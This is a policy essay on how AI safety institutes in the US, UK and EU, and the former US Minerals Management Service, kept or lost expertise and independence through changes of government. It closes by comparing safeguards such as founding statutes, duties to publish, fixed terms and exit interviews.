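On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate the government's AI policy, and chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead it. The Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists three other members: the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the director of the Office of Personnel Management. They report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members, according to *Trump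 announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026). None of the six comes from the Commerce Department.

The force has no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*). It had adopted a charter by mid-October (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). At about the same time, it told AI companies to report incidents and started a 120-day clock (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Because no law backs that demand, compliance depends on companies' wish to stay on good terms with the president, which may be strong.

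On 12 October CNA relayed a report that the administration also planned to transfer three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would answer to Kratsios and Cairncross. Lutnick had reportedly invited the two men to help manage the centre about six months earlier, around the time Burns arrived and left. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. It is unclear whether the formal transfer has happened.

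The task force was still setting the agenda in December. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reported that task force members met on 3 December with six companies that had signed a voluntary AI safety accord. The companies agreed to set up an internal team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December to monitor their models' safety, and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. The published terms give this work to the companies and their auditors and leave the role of the government's own testers unclear, a problem that Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights group, had raised a month earlier.

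### Does the White House link threaten the centre or help it?

Critics fear that officials who want good relations with the AI industry will soften or hide the centre's findings. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center, a legal institute that often criticises Trump, told the Associated Press that the administration was treating model safety as a national security matter that needs secrecy, while neglecting privacy and consumer protection. *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026), from the Brennan Center, had argued in June that outside interests could sway the White House too easily for people to trust its oversight.

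Others think a small unit benefits from being close to powerful people. A White House official attributed the planned transfer to problems coordinating with the Commerce Department. If the centre's managers sit near the people who decide AI policy, their warnings may reach the president in a day. They may also get more than the $10 million a year the centre receives, which is about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget.

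So far, the evidence fits the critics' view better. A White House official reportedly helped to stop the reports, so the link has already reduced the centre's independence, and its budget has not increased since. But nobody has shown that an official altered a finding, though private influence would leave few traces. The centre also never had the independence that a commission had before *Slaughter*, because a commerce secretary could always have told it what to publish, whether or not Kratsios and Cairncross were involved.

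A larger budget would make the hopeful view more convincing. So would a published report, even a heavily edited one, that criticised an American model the administration liked.

### Which parts of the centre survived?

| | End of Biden's term | March 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers with known agreements | OpenAI and Anthropic | Both, in renegotiated or continuing form | Five, after the May announcement |
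| Testing of agents | First experiments ready | Automated and in use | Not known |
| Cyber testing across government | The centre led a joint taskforce | The centre still led it | The Treasury, NSA and CISA lead under the June order |
| Reports on models | Published some | Published some | Stopped |
| Permanent leader | Elizabeth Kelly | None confirmed in the sources | None |

Staff departures are the least documented change at the centre. The Associated Press reports departures but gives no number, and NIST's total of more than 700 losses in 2025 does not show how many came from the centre. The number can't be large, because the centre's budget is so small. Assuming each expert cost $250,000 a year including overheads, $10 million would pay for 40 of them and leave nothing for computing. The move of three senior officials to the White House could therefore matter as much to the centre as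 the loss of a whole division does to the FDA. They would still work for the government, but junior testers could no longer easily ask them why an earlier test had failed.

The centre's agreements survived the change of president, a change of name and a renegotiation. They are its most valuable asset, because it has no legal right to see a model. Its testing methods lasted at least until the spring of 2026, but it stopped publishing and lost its leading role in cyber testing.

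Nobody outside the government can now judge the quality of the centre's findings. The centre might be producing better tests than ever, with help from the NSA. It might also have started telling officials what they want to hear. On 3 December the White House repeated a government assessment that AI companies' recent discoveries in cryptography posed no immediate and widespread threat. The assessment may well be right, but outside cryptographers can't confirm it without seeing the analysis.

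### Most of the disruption came under one president

In the first fourteen months after the handover, the centre lost its first director and got a new name and mission. Over the next eight months, it lost two more directors, its public reports, its lead in cyber testing and its second name. Trump was president throughout, and Lutnick was commerce secretary for all but roughly the first month. Anyone who simply compared the centre under Biden with the centre under Trump would blame the election for changes that came more than a year after it.

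In 2026, AI models began to frighten senior officials. Anthropic's Mythos model was so good at finding weaknesses in software that the company at first held back its release. According to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026), Bessent worried about what it could do to the financial system, and Wiles, who did not usually deal with AI, took his concerns seriously. Trump's first AI advisers, David Sacks and Sriram Krishnan, were leaving their posts, and Cairncross and Bessent were at odds. The centre's work now mattered to several powerful people who had not had to agree about it before.

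The handover still played a part. It removed the officials who had created the institute and believed in its original purpose, and it left the centre without a strong leader to defend its reports in 2026. A different president might also have reacted to Mythos by giving the centre more money and freedom. The history of one agency under one administration isn't enough to separate these causes.

But the timing suggests that attention is itself a danger to a body like this. While few people in the White House cared about the centre, its staff could quietly improve their tests. Attention then brought the centre three more developers in May and an order to stop publishing in June. None of these mid-term changes triggered the preparations the law requires before an election.

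## How did the British AI institute fare through a change of government?

The UK AI institute kept its leaders, its testing programme and its practice of publishing results when Labour replaced the Conservatives in July 2024. It has since changed its name and department, and has changed its director twice. Both governments wanted the institute to succeed, so nobody knows how it would fare under a government that didn't.

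### From Sunak's taskforce to a Labour government

Rishi Sunak's Conservative government set up the Foundation Model Taskforce in 2023 and chose Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, to lead it. Ministers compared it to the Covid-era Vaccine Taskforce, according to ITPro's *Who is Ian Hogarth, the UK’s new leader for AI safety?* The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute that November, at an international summit at Bletchley Park. Sunak's AI adviser, Henry de Zoete, led the work of setting up the institute, according to Oxford Martin School's *Henry de Zoete*.

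Hogarth (2024), in *AI Safety Institute*, reported that the institute had 23 technical researchers in February 2024 and wanted 50 to 60 by the end of the year. He also announced two research directors, Geoffrey Irving from Google DeepMind and the Oxford neuroscientist Chris Summerfield.

De Zoete's job as the prime minister's adviser ended with the July 2024 election, but the institute's leaders stayed. In March 2025 the AI Security Institute's *AISI Team* page still listed Hogarth, Irving, Summerfield and the founding director, Oliver Ilott.

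| Period | Prime minister | Director | Department |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 to July 2024 | Rishi Sunak (Conservative) | Oliver Ilott | Science, Innovation and Technology |
| July 2024 to autumn 2025 | Keir Starmer (Labour) | Oliver Ilott | Science, Innovation and Technology |
| Autumn 2025 to July 2026 | Keir Starmer (Labour) | Adam Beaumont (interim) | Science, Innovation and Technology |
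| From August 2026 | Andy Burnham (Labour) | Henry de Zoete | Cabinet Office |

### The work before and after July 2024

In May 2024, two months before the vote, the AI Security Institute released Inspect, its free software for testing models, and published results for five unnamed models. It carried on in much the same way after the vote. In October and November 2024 it offered research grants of up to £200,000, described what it had learned from its evaluations so far, and released dozens of ready-made tests. In the joint reports with its American counterpart that followed, it named the models.

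Some of that autumn's output must have been in preparation before the election, so it is weak evidence of continuity. The Frontier AI Trends Report of December 2025 is better evidence that the institute retained its knowledge. According to *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025), the report drew on two years of tests of more than 30 models. Staff working under Labour therefore had to find results from Sunak's time and understand them well enough to compare them with new ones.

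The AI Security Institute has kept repeating its measurements. In 2026 it found that leading open-weight models, which anyone can download, were as good at cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. It had put that gap at six to ten months through most of 2025.

The institute can also work quickly. According to *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a New York Times report reprinted in The Indian Express, it was the only government body outside the United States with access to Anthropic's Mythos model when the company announced it in April 2026, and it published its findings six days later. Its testers had recently broken through the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours.

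Most accounts of how good this work is come from the institute or its department, though there are a few outside signs. The journal *Science* published the institute's study of how AI models persuade people, which had more than 76,000 participants, and several other countries' institutes use Inspect. But the institute shares many of its findings privately with the developers, so outsiders cannot check how often its pre-release tests catch something important.

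### A new name and a narrower remit

The institute became the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025, according to a note on Irving in *Why I joined AISI*. The government announced that the institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech and would start a team on criminal misuse with the Home Office.

The institute's research agenda changed less than its new name suggests, so the experts hired under Sunak could mostly continue the work they had come to do. techUK (2025) reported in May that the institute was still studying how to keep AI under human control, how it might disrupt society and how it might manipulate people's opinions. The Civil Service's job advert of June 2026, *Director AISI*, lists the research areas as cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, alignment (making models pursue the aims their developers intend), control and the resilience of society.

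### Growing fast on temporary contracts

By June 2026 the institute had about 200 staff, more than 100 of them technical. If the count of 23 in February 2024 covers the same kinds of job, more than three-quarters of the technical staff had arrived since then. That is about the same share of newcomers as in the earlier example of a regulator that loses 30% of its experts every year. But an institute can grow without losing its veterans, so the newcomers may still have someone to ask. The institute's published figures show its size but not how many people have quit.

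The institute could not have grown so quickly under the ordinary hiring rules. Civil servants normally get their jobs through open competition, but leading AI researchers expect to start work about a week after applying, according to the Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026). The law allows the commission, which regulates government hiring, to make exceptions. In 2024 it began giving the institute "class approvals", which set conditions for a type of job, including technical and behavioural interviews. The institute can then hire several people under those conditions and report back. The commission later raised the department's allowance and offered the method to other organisations.

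This kind of hiring continued after the election. DSIT made three appointments by exception in August 2024. Its *Response* describes that number as typical and says many of the department's recent appointments by exception were technical staff for the institute.

But these exceptions are for a fixed period. In April 2025 the institute appointed a temporary head of testing, with approval for 24 months, according to the Civil Service Commission's *Class Bulk Appointees April September 2025* (2025). Unless the institute extends such appointments or makes them permanent, it could lose the people who know its methods best without any politician deciding to remove them. It also pays less than the private sector, which gives these people a reason to leave.

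Money has been less of a problem. Sunak's government started the taskforce with £100 million. Labour granted the institute £240 million in 2025, and its annual budget is about £66 million, according to Mint's *AI oversight*. In October 2026 the government promised another £120 million, according to AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

### Three directors in about a year

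The bigger changes came under Labour. In autumn 2025 Ilott took a more senior AI post in the same department, and Adam Beaumont, the former chief AI officer of the intelligence agency GCHQ, replaced him as interim director, as Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* reported. Liz Kendall had just replaced Peter Kyle as technology secretary, and Kanishka Narayan had just become the minister responsible for the institute. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, had also taken a second job in August as the prime minister's AI adviser.

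Then Starmer resigned, and Andy Burnham replaced him as prime minister on 20 July 2026. Burnham removed Kendall, promoted Narayan to attend cabinet and dissolved the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, according to The Straits Times' *Burnham picks Narayan as first British AI minister to attend Cabinet*. The institute moved to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister (Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes*).

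Hogarth, still the institute's chair, warned that civil servants leave when governments reorganise them at random, according to Raconteur's *Does Burnham’s AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?* It is too early to say whether that has happened here.

The appointments that followed should have limited the damage. In August de Zoete became director and Nate Burnikell became chief strategy officer, while Beaumont returned to GCHQ (UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026)). De Zoete had helped create the institute. Burnikell is a career official who was head of safety in the original taskforce and has worked at the institute ever since, according to his official biography, *Nate Burnikell*. He can probably explain why the staff chose a particular test in 2023, which an outside recruit could not.

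Leung gave up both her full-time jobs at the end of September for personal reasons, but stayed on as vice-chair (Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026)). The June job advert described two equal leaders, a director responsible for policy, national security and operations, and a chief research officer responsible for the science. This arrangement may also have made the institute less dependent on any one person.

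### Why the election did so little damage

Britain's permanent civil service seems to be only a partial explanation for how the institute fared. Officials in its parent department, including Ilott, stayed after the election, and the access talks beforehand gave them a chance to hear Labour's plans. But the US AI centre also had career staff in an established department, and it still lost its director within weeks. Many of the British institute's experts are also not permanent staff.

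The British institute also differed in having few political posts. Its research leaders came from universities and AI companies to do technical work, whereas the first director of the American centre came from Biden's White House. The nearest British equivalent, de Zoete, worked for Prime Minister Sunak and left when Sunak did.

The money already committed probably helped the institute for the first few months, but it cannot explain much after that, because Labour itself decided on the £240 million of 2025.

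That leaves cross-party support, which has the best evidence. Sunak was still defending the institute in 2026, telling the New York Times that companies "can't be left to mark their own homework". Labour kept his chair, increased the funding and eventually chose his former adviser to lead the institute. That adviser had also been a special adviser (a minister's political aide) from 2010 to 2013. By contrast, Collin Burns reportedly lost the top job at the US AI centre because he had worked at Anthropic.

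One friendly handover is not enough to tell how much each of these four causes contributed, because they all pushed toward the same outcome. A hostile government might see the institute as an obstacle to American investment, or as an expensive legacy of its opponents. It could easily dismantle the institute. No statute sets out the institute's duties, so a prime minister could close it without asking Parliament to repeal anything. Ministers could also let the temporary contracts run out and not replace the staff.

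No government has tried to stop the institute from publishing bad news, either. In November 2026 its leaders wrote to Burnham that current safety techniques "have significant limitations" and that no reliable evidence shows they will be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. The blunt warning was convenient for the prime minister, who asked the institute to publish the letter and used it to argue for an international agreement on AI (10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*). A finding that embarrassed a minister, or a company about to build a large data centre in Britain, would better test the norm that the institute can publish bad news.

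### Access without a law

The institute had no legal right to see models, which became a serious problem in September 2026. According to *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026), Politico reported that the White House had asked developers to withhold new models from the institute until American agencies had reviewed them, and access returned after 17 days.

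How much access the institute lost is unclear. In a letter published that month, the institute said Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States could use its Mythos 5.1 model, but ministers never confirmed a wider loss, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. On 12 October, Narayan confirmed that testing had resumed, with Google's Gemini 4 Argon among the models, but admitted that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

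A foreign government therefore interfered with the institute's work more than any British election has. A British law would only partly solve this. Parliament could require developers to submit models for testing before selling them in Britain, but a company under pressure from Washington might delay its British launch. Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that the institute should rely less on early access and do more to support British testing firms and research into ways of verifying what AI systems do.

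Labour promised in its 2024 manifesto to introduce binding rules for the few companies that build the most powerful models. The institute still had no powers of its own in November 2026, despite the House of Commons committee's call for a separate regulator. The government's nearest plan is to amend the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, introduced in November 2025. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the amendments would cover the reporting of serious AI incidents and near misses, and make sure that somebody can review them properly. None of the measures Narayan described would entitle the institute to see a model before its release.

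### The EU AI Office

The European Commission, the EU's executive, set up its AI Office in 2024 to help enforce the AI Act. This law gives the Commission much stronger powers over general-purpose models than the British institute has. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model and order its developer to restrict it or withdraw it from the market. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. As adopted in 2024, the Act set these enforcement powers to begin on 2 August 2026.

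The office has also been through a change of political leadership. A new Commission took office in December 2024, and Henna Virkkunen became responsible for technology. The office's first head, Lucilla Sioli, a long-serving Commission official, stayed on. But Ursula von der Leyen remained the Commission's president, so this handover was about as friendly as the British one. The office also hires some technical specialists on temporary contracts, and could lose their knowledge in the same way.

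Legal powers would help the office most after a bad handover. Developers would still have to answer its requests even if its relations with them broke down, and new staff could start from those answers. The law does less to protect the office from its own superiors. The office is part of the Commission and has no independence from it, so commissioners who wanted to avoid a trade dispute with Washington could leave the powers unused. Their successors could start using them again without a new law, as the EPA did with the pollution laws after Gorsuch left.

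## Which safeguards work, and when should they give way?

Some regulators have habits that a new government ought to break. An agency may be too close to the industry it oversees, or attached to a policy that voters have just rejected. A rule that stops a minister from silencing good inspectors may also stop the minister from reforming bad ones. Anyone choosing safeguards therefore has to decide first what the safeguards should protect.

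### Neutral competence and responsiveness

In a decades-long debate among political scientists, one side defends neutral competence. Hugh Heclo, whose definition the Cato Institute quotes, described it as giving partisan bosses one's cooperation and "best independent judgment of the issues", while staying uncommitted enough to do the same for their successors. An inspector who follows this ideal tells a minister that a plant's relief valve is inadequate, even if the minister wants the plant open by spring. If the minister uses his legal power to open it anyway, she helps carry out the decision. When the other party takes office, she treats its minister the same way.

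Terry Moe made the case for responsiveness in 1985. As Lewis (2009) summarises it, people hold a president accountable for the performance of the whole government, so he moves decisions into the White House and politicises the agencies. Moe doubted that career staff would follow a president's lead. He also thought that a president, as a politician, cares more about whether his staff meet his political needs than about how effective they are. Responsiveness also has a democratic justification, since elections mean little if the winner cannot change what agencies do.

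Both sides studied the Bureau of the Budget, now the Office of Management and Budget, which checks agencies' spending plans and proposed laws for the president. It moved into the president's office in 1939. According to the Miller Center's *'The instruments with which to work'*, its professional staff grew from barely 40 in the mid-1930s to nearly 600 after a decade there. Most were career officials, and the bureau's neutral competence rested on their expertise and institutional memory. Moe thought that presidents had found the bureau unresponsive. Wolf re-examined its record from 1939 to 1948 in *Neutral and Responsive Competence* and treated neutral competence and responsiveness as compatible.

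The career of Roger Jones, a budget official, gives Wolf some support. Rudalevige (2020), in *Central Clearance as Presidential Management*, describes how, after the Democrats lost Congress in 1946, the bureau's director looked for a Republican to run the division that handled President Truman's bills and chose Jones, a career official. During the 1948 election campaign, Jones's staff did politically useful work for a president of the other party by drawing up a checklist of items for the messages Truman sent to Congress to show how he differed from it. Forty years later Paul O'Neill, a former deputy director, told the agency's staff that presidents need "neutral competence – better yet, neutral brilliance" that can survive a change of party.

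Francis Rourke, a political scientist, observed that neutral competence has been most acceptable to presidents with modest plans for change. More ambitious leaders suspect officials of bias or even sabotage, and the War on Poverty programmes of the 1960s gave neutral experts only a secondary role. A regulator is therefore most likely to lose its neutral experts under leaders who plan to change many old rules, even though those leaders most need someone to explain those rules.

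Moe's argument is stronger for policy than for facts. A president whom voters will blame for an explosion has a strong claim to decide how much risk to accept, but he still needs to know whether a safety valve works. If staff tell him what he wants to hear, he will be held responsible for a risk he did not know he was taking.

### The Minerals Management Service and regulatory capture

The Minerals Management Service (MMS), a unit of the US Interior Department, had norms that deserved to end. It leased seabed to oil companies, collected the government's share of the revenue and inspected rigs for safety. On 20 April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico. Eleven workers died, and the well spilled more than four million barrels of oil.

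President Obama then set up the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, which reported in January 2011. The commission traced the immediate causes to mistakes by BP and two contractors. It listed nine decisions that had raised the risk, one of which MMS had approved. It also criticised the agency's dual duty to promote offshore oil production and keep it safe. Politicians wanted the revenue, and companies wanted quick permits. The commission wrote that "from birth, MMS had a built-in incentive to promote offshore drilling", as quoted in Safety+Health's *Blame to go around*.

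Regulatory capture happens when a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees instead of the public. Bribery, friendship, or the hope of a job in the industry can cause it. At the MMS office in Lake Charles, Louisiana, many inspectors had worked for oil companies and had known their industry contacts since childhood. The Department of the Interior Office of Inspector General's *Island Operating Company, et. al* (2010) found that staff there had widely accepted gifts from companies, such as meals and entry to shooting contests. One inspector wrote in an email that he took gifts only from "good friends that I wouldn't write up anyway", though he later denied doing anyone a favour in return. The report also found that an inspector had examined one company's platforms four times while negotiating a job with it.

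These inspectors had the outside relationships and practical knowledge that normally make a regulator better at its work. A former rig worker knows where valves wear out, but he may be reluctant to report a worn one if his oldest friend runs the platform. A regulator needs people who know how rigs work, so it can't solve this by refusing to hire from the industry. MMS instead promised more ethics training for inspectors and controls such as a two-year waiting period.

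Federal rules already prohibited most of these gifts. Every MMS employee in the Gulf region received ethics training each year, yet only one declared any gifts or paid travel between 2005 and 2009. The norm changed after MMS dismissed a regional supervisor, Don Howard, in January 2007 for accepting a gift from a drilling contractor. Gift-taking then fell sharply, under the same president and more than three years before the spill, so enforcing an existing rule did more to change the norm than an election did. The inspector general's staff finished their report three weeks before the explosion, so it does not connect the gifts to the accident.

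Other failures had more to do with safety. The Denver Post's *Tracking down Minerals Management Service's dysfunctional history of drilling oversight* (2010), based on internal documents, reported that MMS had suppressed warnings from its own scientists and accepted a BP spill plan that listed walruses among the Gulf's marine mammals. When a consultant warned that the device meant to stop a blowout might not work in deep water, MMS required no changes.

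Capture may not be the whole explanation. Carrigan's *Reform in Real Time* shows that politicians and the public had been moving towards more drilling for years. MMS staff testified at 22 congressional hearings dealing with offshore regulation between 1982 and 1995, but at only one in the next 14 years. In a Gallup poll in early 2010, people who put economic growth ahead of the environment outnumbered those with the opposite view by 15 percentage points. Even the agency's critics focused mostly on revenue. Brian told Congress in *Testimony of POGO's Danielle Brian* that her watchdog group had published five reports on MMS since 1995, primarily about lost revenue.

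If Carrigan is right, MMS was very responsive to elected leaders, and this was part of the problem. But companies also lobbied those leaders, so some of the political pressure on MMS came from industry. Neutral competence elsewhere in government did not protect MMS either. MMS once proposed requiring companies to report more about offshore incidents, but dropped the idea after the Office of Management and Budget, Jones's old agency, agreed with the companies that it would cost too much.

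In May 2010 Interior Secretary Ken Salazar ordered that MMS be split into separate bodies for leasing, safety and revenue. He called the report on gifts another reason to "clean house", according to the Department of the Interior's *Salazar* (2010). Carrigan found that daily work changed little and considers the reform largely symbolic. The leasing and safety bureaus shared an office in New Orleans and a computer system, and an official said staff could still "walk down the hall" to colleagues in the other bureau.

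The government did at least keep the experts together after the spill. MMS had worked with the industry on a standard for managing safety risks since the early 1990s and had begun drafting a rule in 2006. Companies had opposed the rule, but the staff made the standard binding within six months of the spill. If the government had dismissed everyone to end the old culture, this would probably have taken much longer.

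### Telling a policy from a truthful finding

A new government should be free to change how much risk it accepts and how it weighs safety against cost, but not what inspectors report as fact. In most cases, we can tell the two kinds of change apart by asking whether the government would follow the same practice if the finding had come out the other way.

A minister who allows all plants to use a cheaper relief valve is setting a policy that voters can judge, because the rule applies regardless of how a plant's last inspection went. If he reads every inspection report before publication and holds back the ones that criticise plants, the public sees only good results and has no reason to believe them. Opening more seabed to drilling is also a policy by this test, even if it is unwise. The gifts at Lake Charles fail the test because an inspector might record a violation on one platform and overlook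 the same violation on a friend's.

The Supreme Court held in *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2009) that an agency changing a policy must give good reasons but need not prove that the new policy is better than the old one. The agency must give a more detailed explanation if the new policy rests on facts that contradict its earlier findings.

The question about opposite findings does not detect two kinds of case. A government can avoid bad news by never collecting the information. No law required offshore companies to report near misses, so MMS had no such reports to suppress. A government can also withhold good and bad findings alike, as when the US AI centre's publications stopped. A second question, whether anyone outside the minister's control can still find out, covers both cases. If no one can, the government should have to explain why and say how long this will last.

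These questions do not justify keeping every procedure that staff like. For example, a regulator can replace a longer hearing with a shorter one if the findings are equally reliable.

### A founding statute

If a legislature establishes a regulator and its duties in law, a minister needs a new law to abolish it. The US Minerals Management Service lacked this protection because one interior secretary created it by order in 1982, and another split it up by order 28 years later. A hostile minister can still leave a regulator's legal powers unused, but a later government can use them again, which helped the EPA recover after 1983.

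The National Commission recommended that Congress write a separate statute for a new offshore safety agency, partly to insulate it from pressure to produce more oil. The recommendation came from experts who had studied one disaster closely, but it does not show that such statutes work.

A statute also makes mistakes harder to correct. MMS's duty to promote "expeditious and orderly development" came from a 1978 law, so no secretary could cancel it. Salazar could announce his reorganisation about a month after the explosion because the structure of MMS was not set in law. A sensible compromise is to put the agency's existence, main duties and reporting obligations in the statute and leave its internal organisation to its leaders.

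### Fixed and staggered terms

Since *Slaughter*, a fixed term at most American commissions no longer prevents an early dismissal. It still sets the date when the post is next due to come free, and makes it more conspicuous if a president dismisses the member sooner. If the members' terms also end in different years, newcomers normally join colleagues who know the pending cases.

The evidence on fixed terms is mixed. Of the four FAA administrators whose five-year terms continued after the presidency changed parties, two served to the end and two left early. The National Commission proposed that the head of offshore safety serve a term of five or six years and have an engineering or technical background. The background requirement may be more useful in the United States now. A president can remove a qualified director at will, but the law would still prevent him from choosing a replacement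 who has never worked with the technology.

A fixed term can leave a new government with an agency head who opposes its policies. This is now less of a problem in the United States, because the president can usually dismiss that person, but fixed terms also offer less protection for the same reason.

### A senior career deputy

A career deputy can run the regulator while the top post is empty. When a new head asks why the agency once accepted an unusual relief valve, the deputy can answer, or at least knows whom to ask.

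Senior career officials can last through several handovers. Lee Lofthus, for example, was the senior official for administration at the US Department of Justice from 2006 to 2022, under four presidents, and led its transition planning from 2008. The Partnership for Public Service reports that about half of the officials who directed agencies' transition planning in 2020 had also done so in 2016. Nobody has compared regulators that have a strong career deputy with those that don't, so the deputy's benefit to the agency's work is plausible but unmeasured.

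A new head who relies on one deputy hears only one version of the agency's history. Senior staff can also pass on bad habits. An MMS supervisor told investigators that he had thought the companies' shooting contests were acceptable because senior managers attended them. In the United States, new leaders can also reassign a career executive after a few months, or sooner if the agency has only an acting head. A regulator can reduce all of these risks by making sure that two people with different backgrounds know the most important cases.

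### Written precedents and reasons

If a regulator records why it made a decision, a new head who wants to reverse it has specific reasons to answer. US courts can strengthen this safeguard somewhat by enforcing the procedures for making rules. In June 2010 MMS issued an emergency safety directive to offshore operators without first asking for public comment. A federal court ruled in October that the directive had no legal force because MMS had skipped this required step. By then the agency had published an interim rule containing many of the same requirements, so the ruling probably did little harm to safety.

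As that example also shows, rules that require leaders to give reasons for changes slow down those trying to improve safety as much as those trying to weaken it. A new head can also always write a competent justification for a change made for other reasons.

Written reasons preserve arguments better than they preserve skills, and officials who expect outsiders to read their reasons may leave out the awkward ones. A regulator can at least keep the reasons short and attach them to the decision, where the next person to reopen the case will see them.

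### A legal duty to publish findings

Officials can stop a regulator's reports with an instruction that nobody outside ever sees, unless the law requires publication. If it does, a minister who wants to stop the reports has to break the law or persuade the legislature to change it. The FDA, for instance, has to report to Congress each year on its review deadlines, and it kept doing so after the 2025 cuts, including the goals it was missing.

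Outsiders can also publish. Interior's inspector general normally gives an agency 90 days to respond to a report before sending the report to congressional committees and posting it online. After the Deepwater Horizon explosion, the acting inspector general released the Lake Charles report early, and did not need the agreement of the agency it criticised.

A duty to publish is less useful when the underlying information is incomplete. The National Commission noted that the United States had the highest reported rate of deaths in offshore drilling among comparable countries but the lowest reporting of injuries, which suggests that companies left many injuries unreported. It recommended that companies also report near misses and that the data be public.

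Companies may tell a regulator less if they expect the information to appear in a public report. A minister can also comply with the letter of the law by publishing late and saying little. The law should therefore set a deadline for publication, require the report to include the main conclusion, and specify who decides what to remove.

### Outside advisory committees

A committee of outside experts can remember what the staff have forgotten and ask questions in public that an employee might be afraid to ask. The FDA's panel on Capricor's muscular dystrophy treatment in July 2026 gave outsiders a reason to trust a disputed rejection. After the 2010 spill, the Interior Department set up a permanent committee to advise the secretary on offshore safety.

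But a committee is easy to get rid of. The FDA held far fewer advisory meetings in 2025 without any change in the law. In June 2025 Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, dismissed all 17 members of the committee that advises the government on who should receive which vaccines, and appointed new members. Replacing members does more damage than cancelling a meeting, because the public may still believe the committee's advice is independent.

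Outside bodies are also open to capture. The National Commission urged oil companies to create a safety institute separate from the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's trade association, so that lobbying would not affect its work. Two months later the association announced a safety centre within its own organisation. Committee members who know an industry well usually have ties to it, so a committee needs to declare those ties and include some people without them.

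### Fee funding

Between the mid-1980s and 2009, deepwater oil production in the Gulf boomed, but the MMS budget for leasing and regulation stayed flat or fell for much of that time. Inspection fees from companies were about $10 million a year, or 3% of the budget of the agency that briefly replaced MMS. The National Commission wanted companies to pay the full cost of regulation, as telecommunications companies do. The regulator's income could then grow with its work, and it could afford experienced engineers.

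Fees and other funding from outside the annual budget give an agency only limited protection from a hostile government. Banks' insurance premiums fund the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, and the Federal Reserve normally funds the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, so neither depends on an annual vote in Congress. Yet in 2025 both lost a larger share of their staff than the EPA, which relies mainly on taxes. A leader who wants a smaller agency can cut staff even when there is money to pay them. Pasachoff, in *The President's Budget as a Source of Agency Policy Control*, identifies seven ways the White House uses the budget to control agencies, including supervising how they spend money they already have.

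Fee funding can also tie a regulator to the industry. If a regulator earns more by issuing more permits, it has a reason to issue them. Demand for revenue pushed MMS to favour production even though the money it collected from oil companies went to the government rather than to its own budget. Companies that pay for a regulator may also demand something in return, as drug companies did when they agreed to pay fees in exchange for faster FDA reviews. A flat annual charge on every company, set by law, avoids the worst of these problems because the regulator earns the same whether it approves or rejects an application.

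### Overlap between leaders

Overlap means a departing leader or expert works beside the successor for a few weeks. This is one of the few safeguards that can pass on tacit knowledge, because the two can handle real cases together. An inspector who visits a plant with her predecessor can hear him ask where the operator measured the corrosion.

Regulators need overlap between outgoing and incoming leaders even when a president is re-elected. The Partnership for Public Service found that an average of 46% of cabinet secretaries, deputy secretaries and undersecretaries left between election day and six months into the second terms of Clinton, George W. Bush and Obama. A change of party can make overlap difficult, but none occurred in these cases.

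After a change of party, new leaders may reasonably not want their predecessors to stay on. A departing head may use the overlap to defend old decisions, and staff may not know whose instructions to follow. It is safer to let the outgoing head advise without authority, or to arrange the overlap one level down, among the experts. The main cost is paying two salaries for one job. The evidence is limited to a few cases, such as the new Federal Reserve chair whose predecessor stayed on the board, and the British health officials who had to email a former colleague because nobody had arranged a handover.

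### Structured exit interviews

A departing official can rarely list everything he knows, but he remembers more if a colleague asks about particular cases. A good interviewer would take three recent safety cases and ask which pages he read first, what made him suspicious and whom he telephoned. His successor should be in the room, because she will know which answers she doesn't understand. The regulator can then file a short summary with each case.

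An exit interview takes a day or two of two people's time. There seems to be no good study of whether exit interviews work at regulators, and the notes have the same general problem as other documents. A leaver may also be bitter, or unwilling to criticise former colleagues on the record. Exit interviews fail completely if people leave suddenly or in large numbers, as many did in 2025. Interviewing key experts every year, whether or not they plan to leave, avoids that problem.

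### What can defeat each safeguard

This table lists safeguards from most to least resistant to a hostile minister. No study has compared them, so the ratings are judgements based mainly on American cases.

| Safeguard | Neglect | Hostile minister | Budget cut | New legislation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founding statute | Holds | Holds, but powers may go unused | Weakens | Fails |
| Legal duty to publish | Weakens | Weakens; reports get late and thin | Weakens | Fails |
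| Written precedents and reasons | Fails | Weakens; new reasons replace old | Holds | Weakens |
| Fee funding | Holds | Weakens; staff can still go | Mostly holds | Fails |
| Exit interviews | Fails | Weakens; managers may continue quietly | Weakens | Holds |
| Senior career deputy | Weakens | Fails | Weakens | Weakens |
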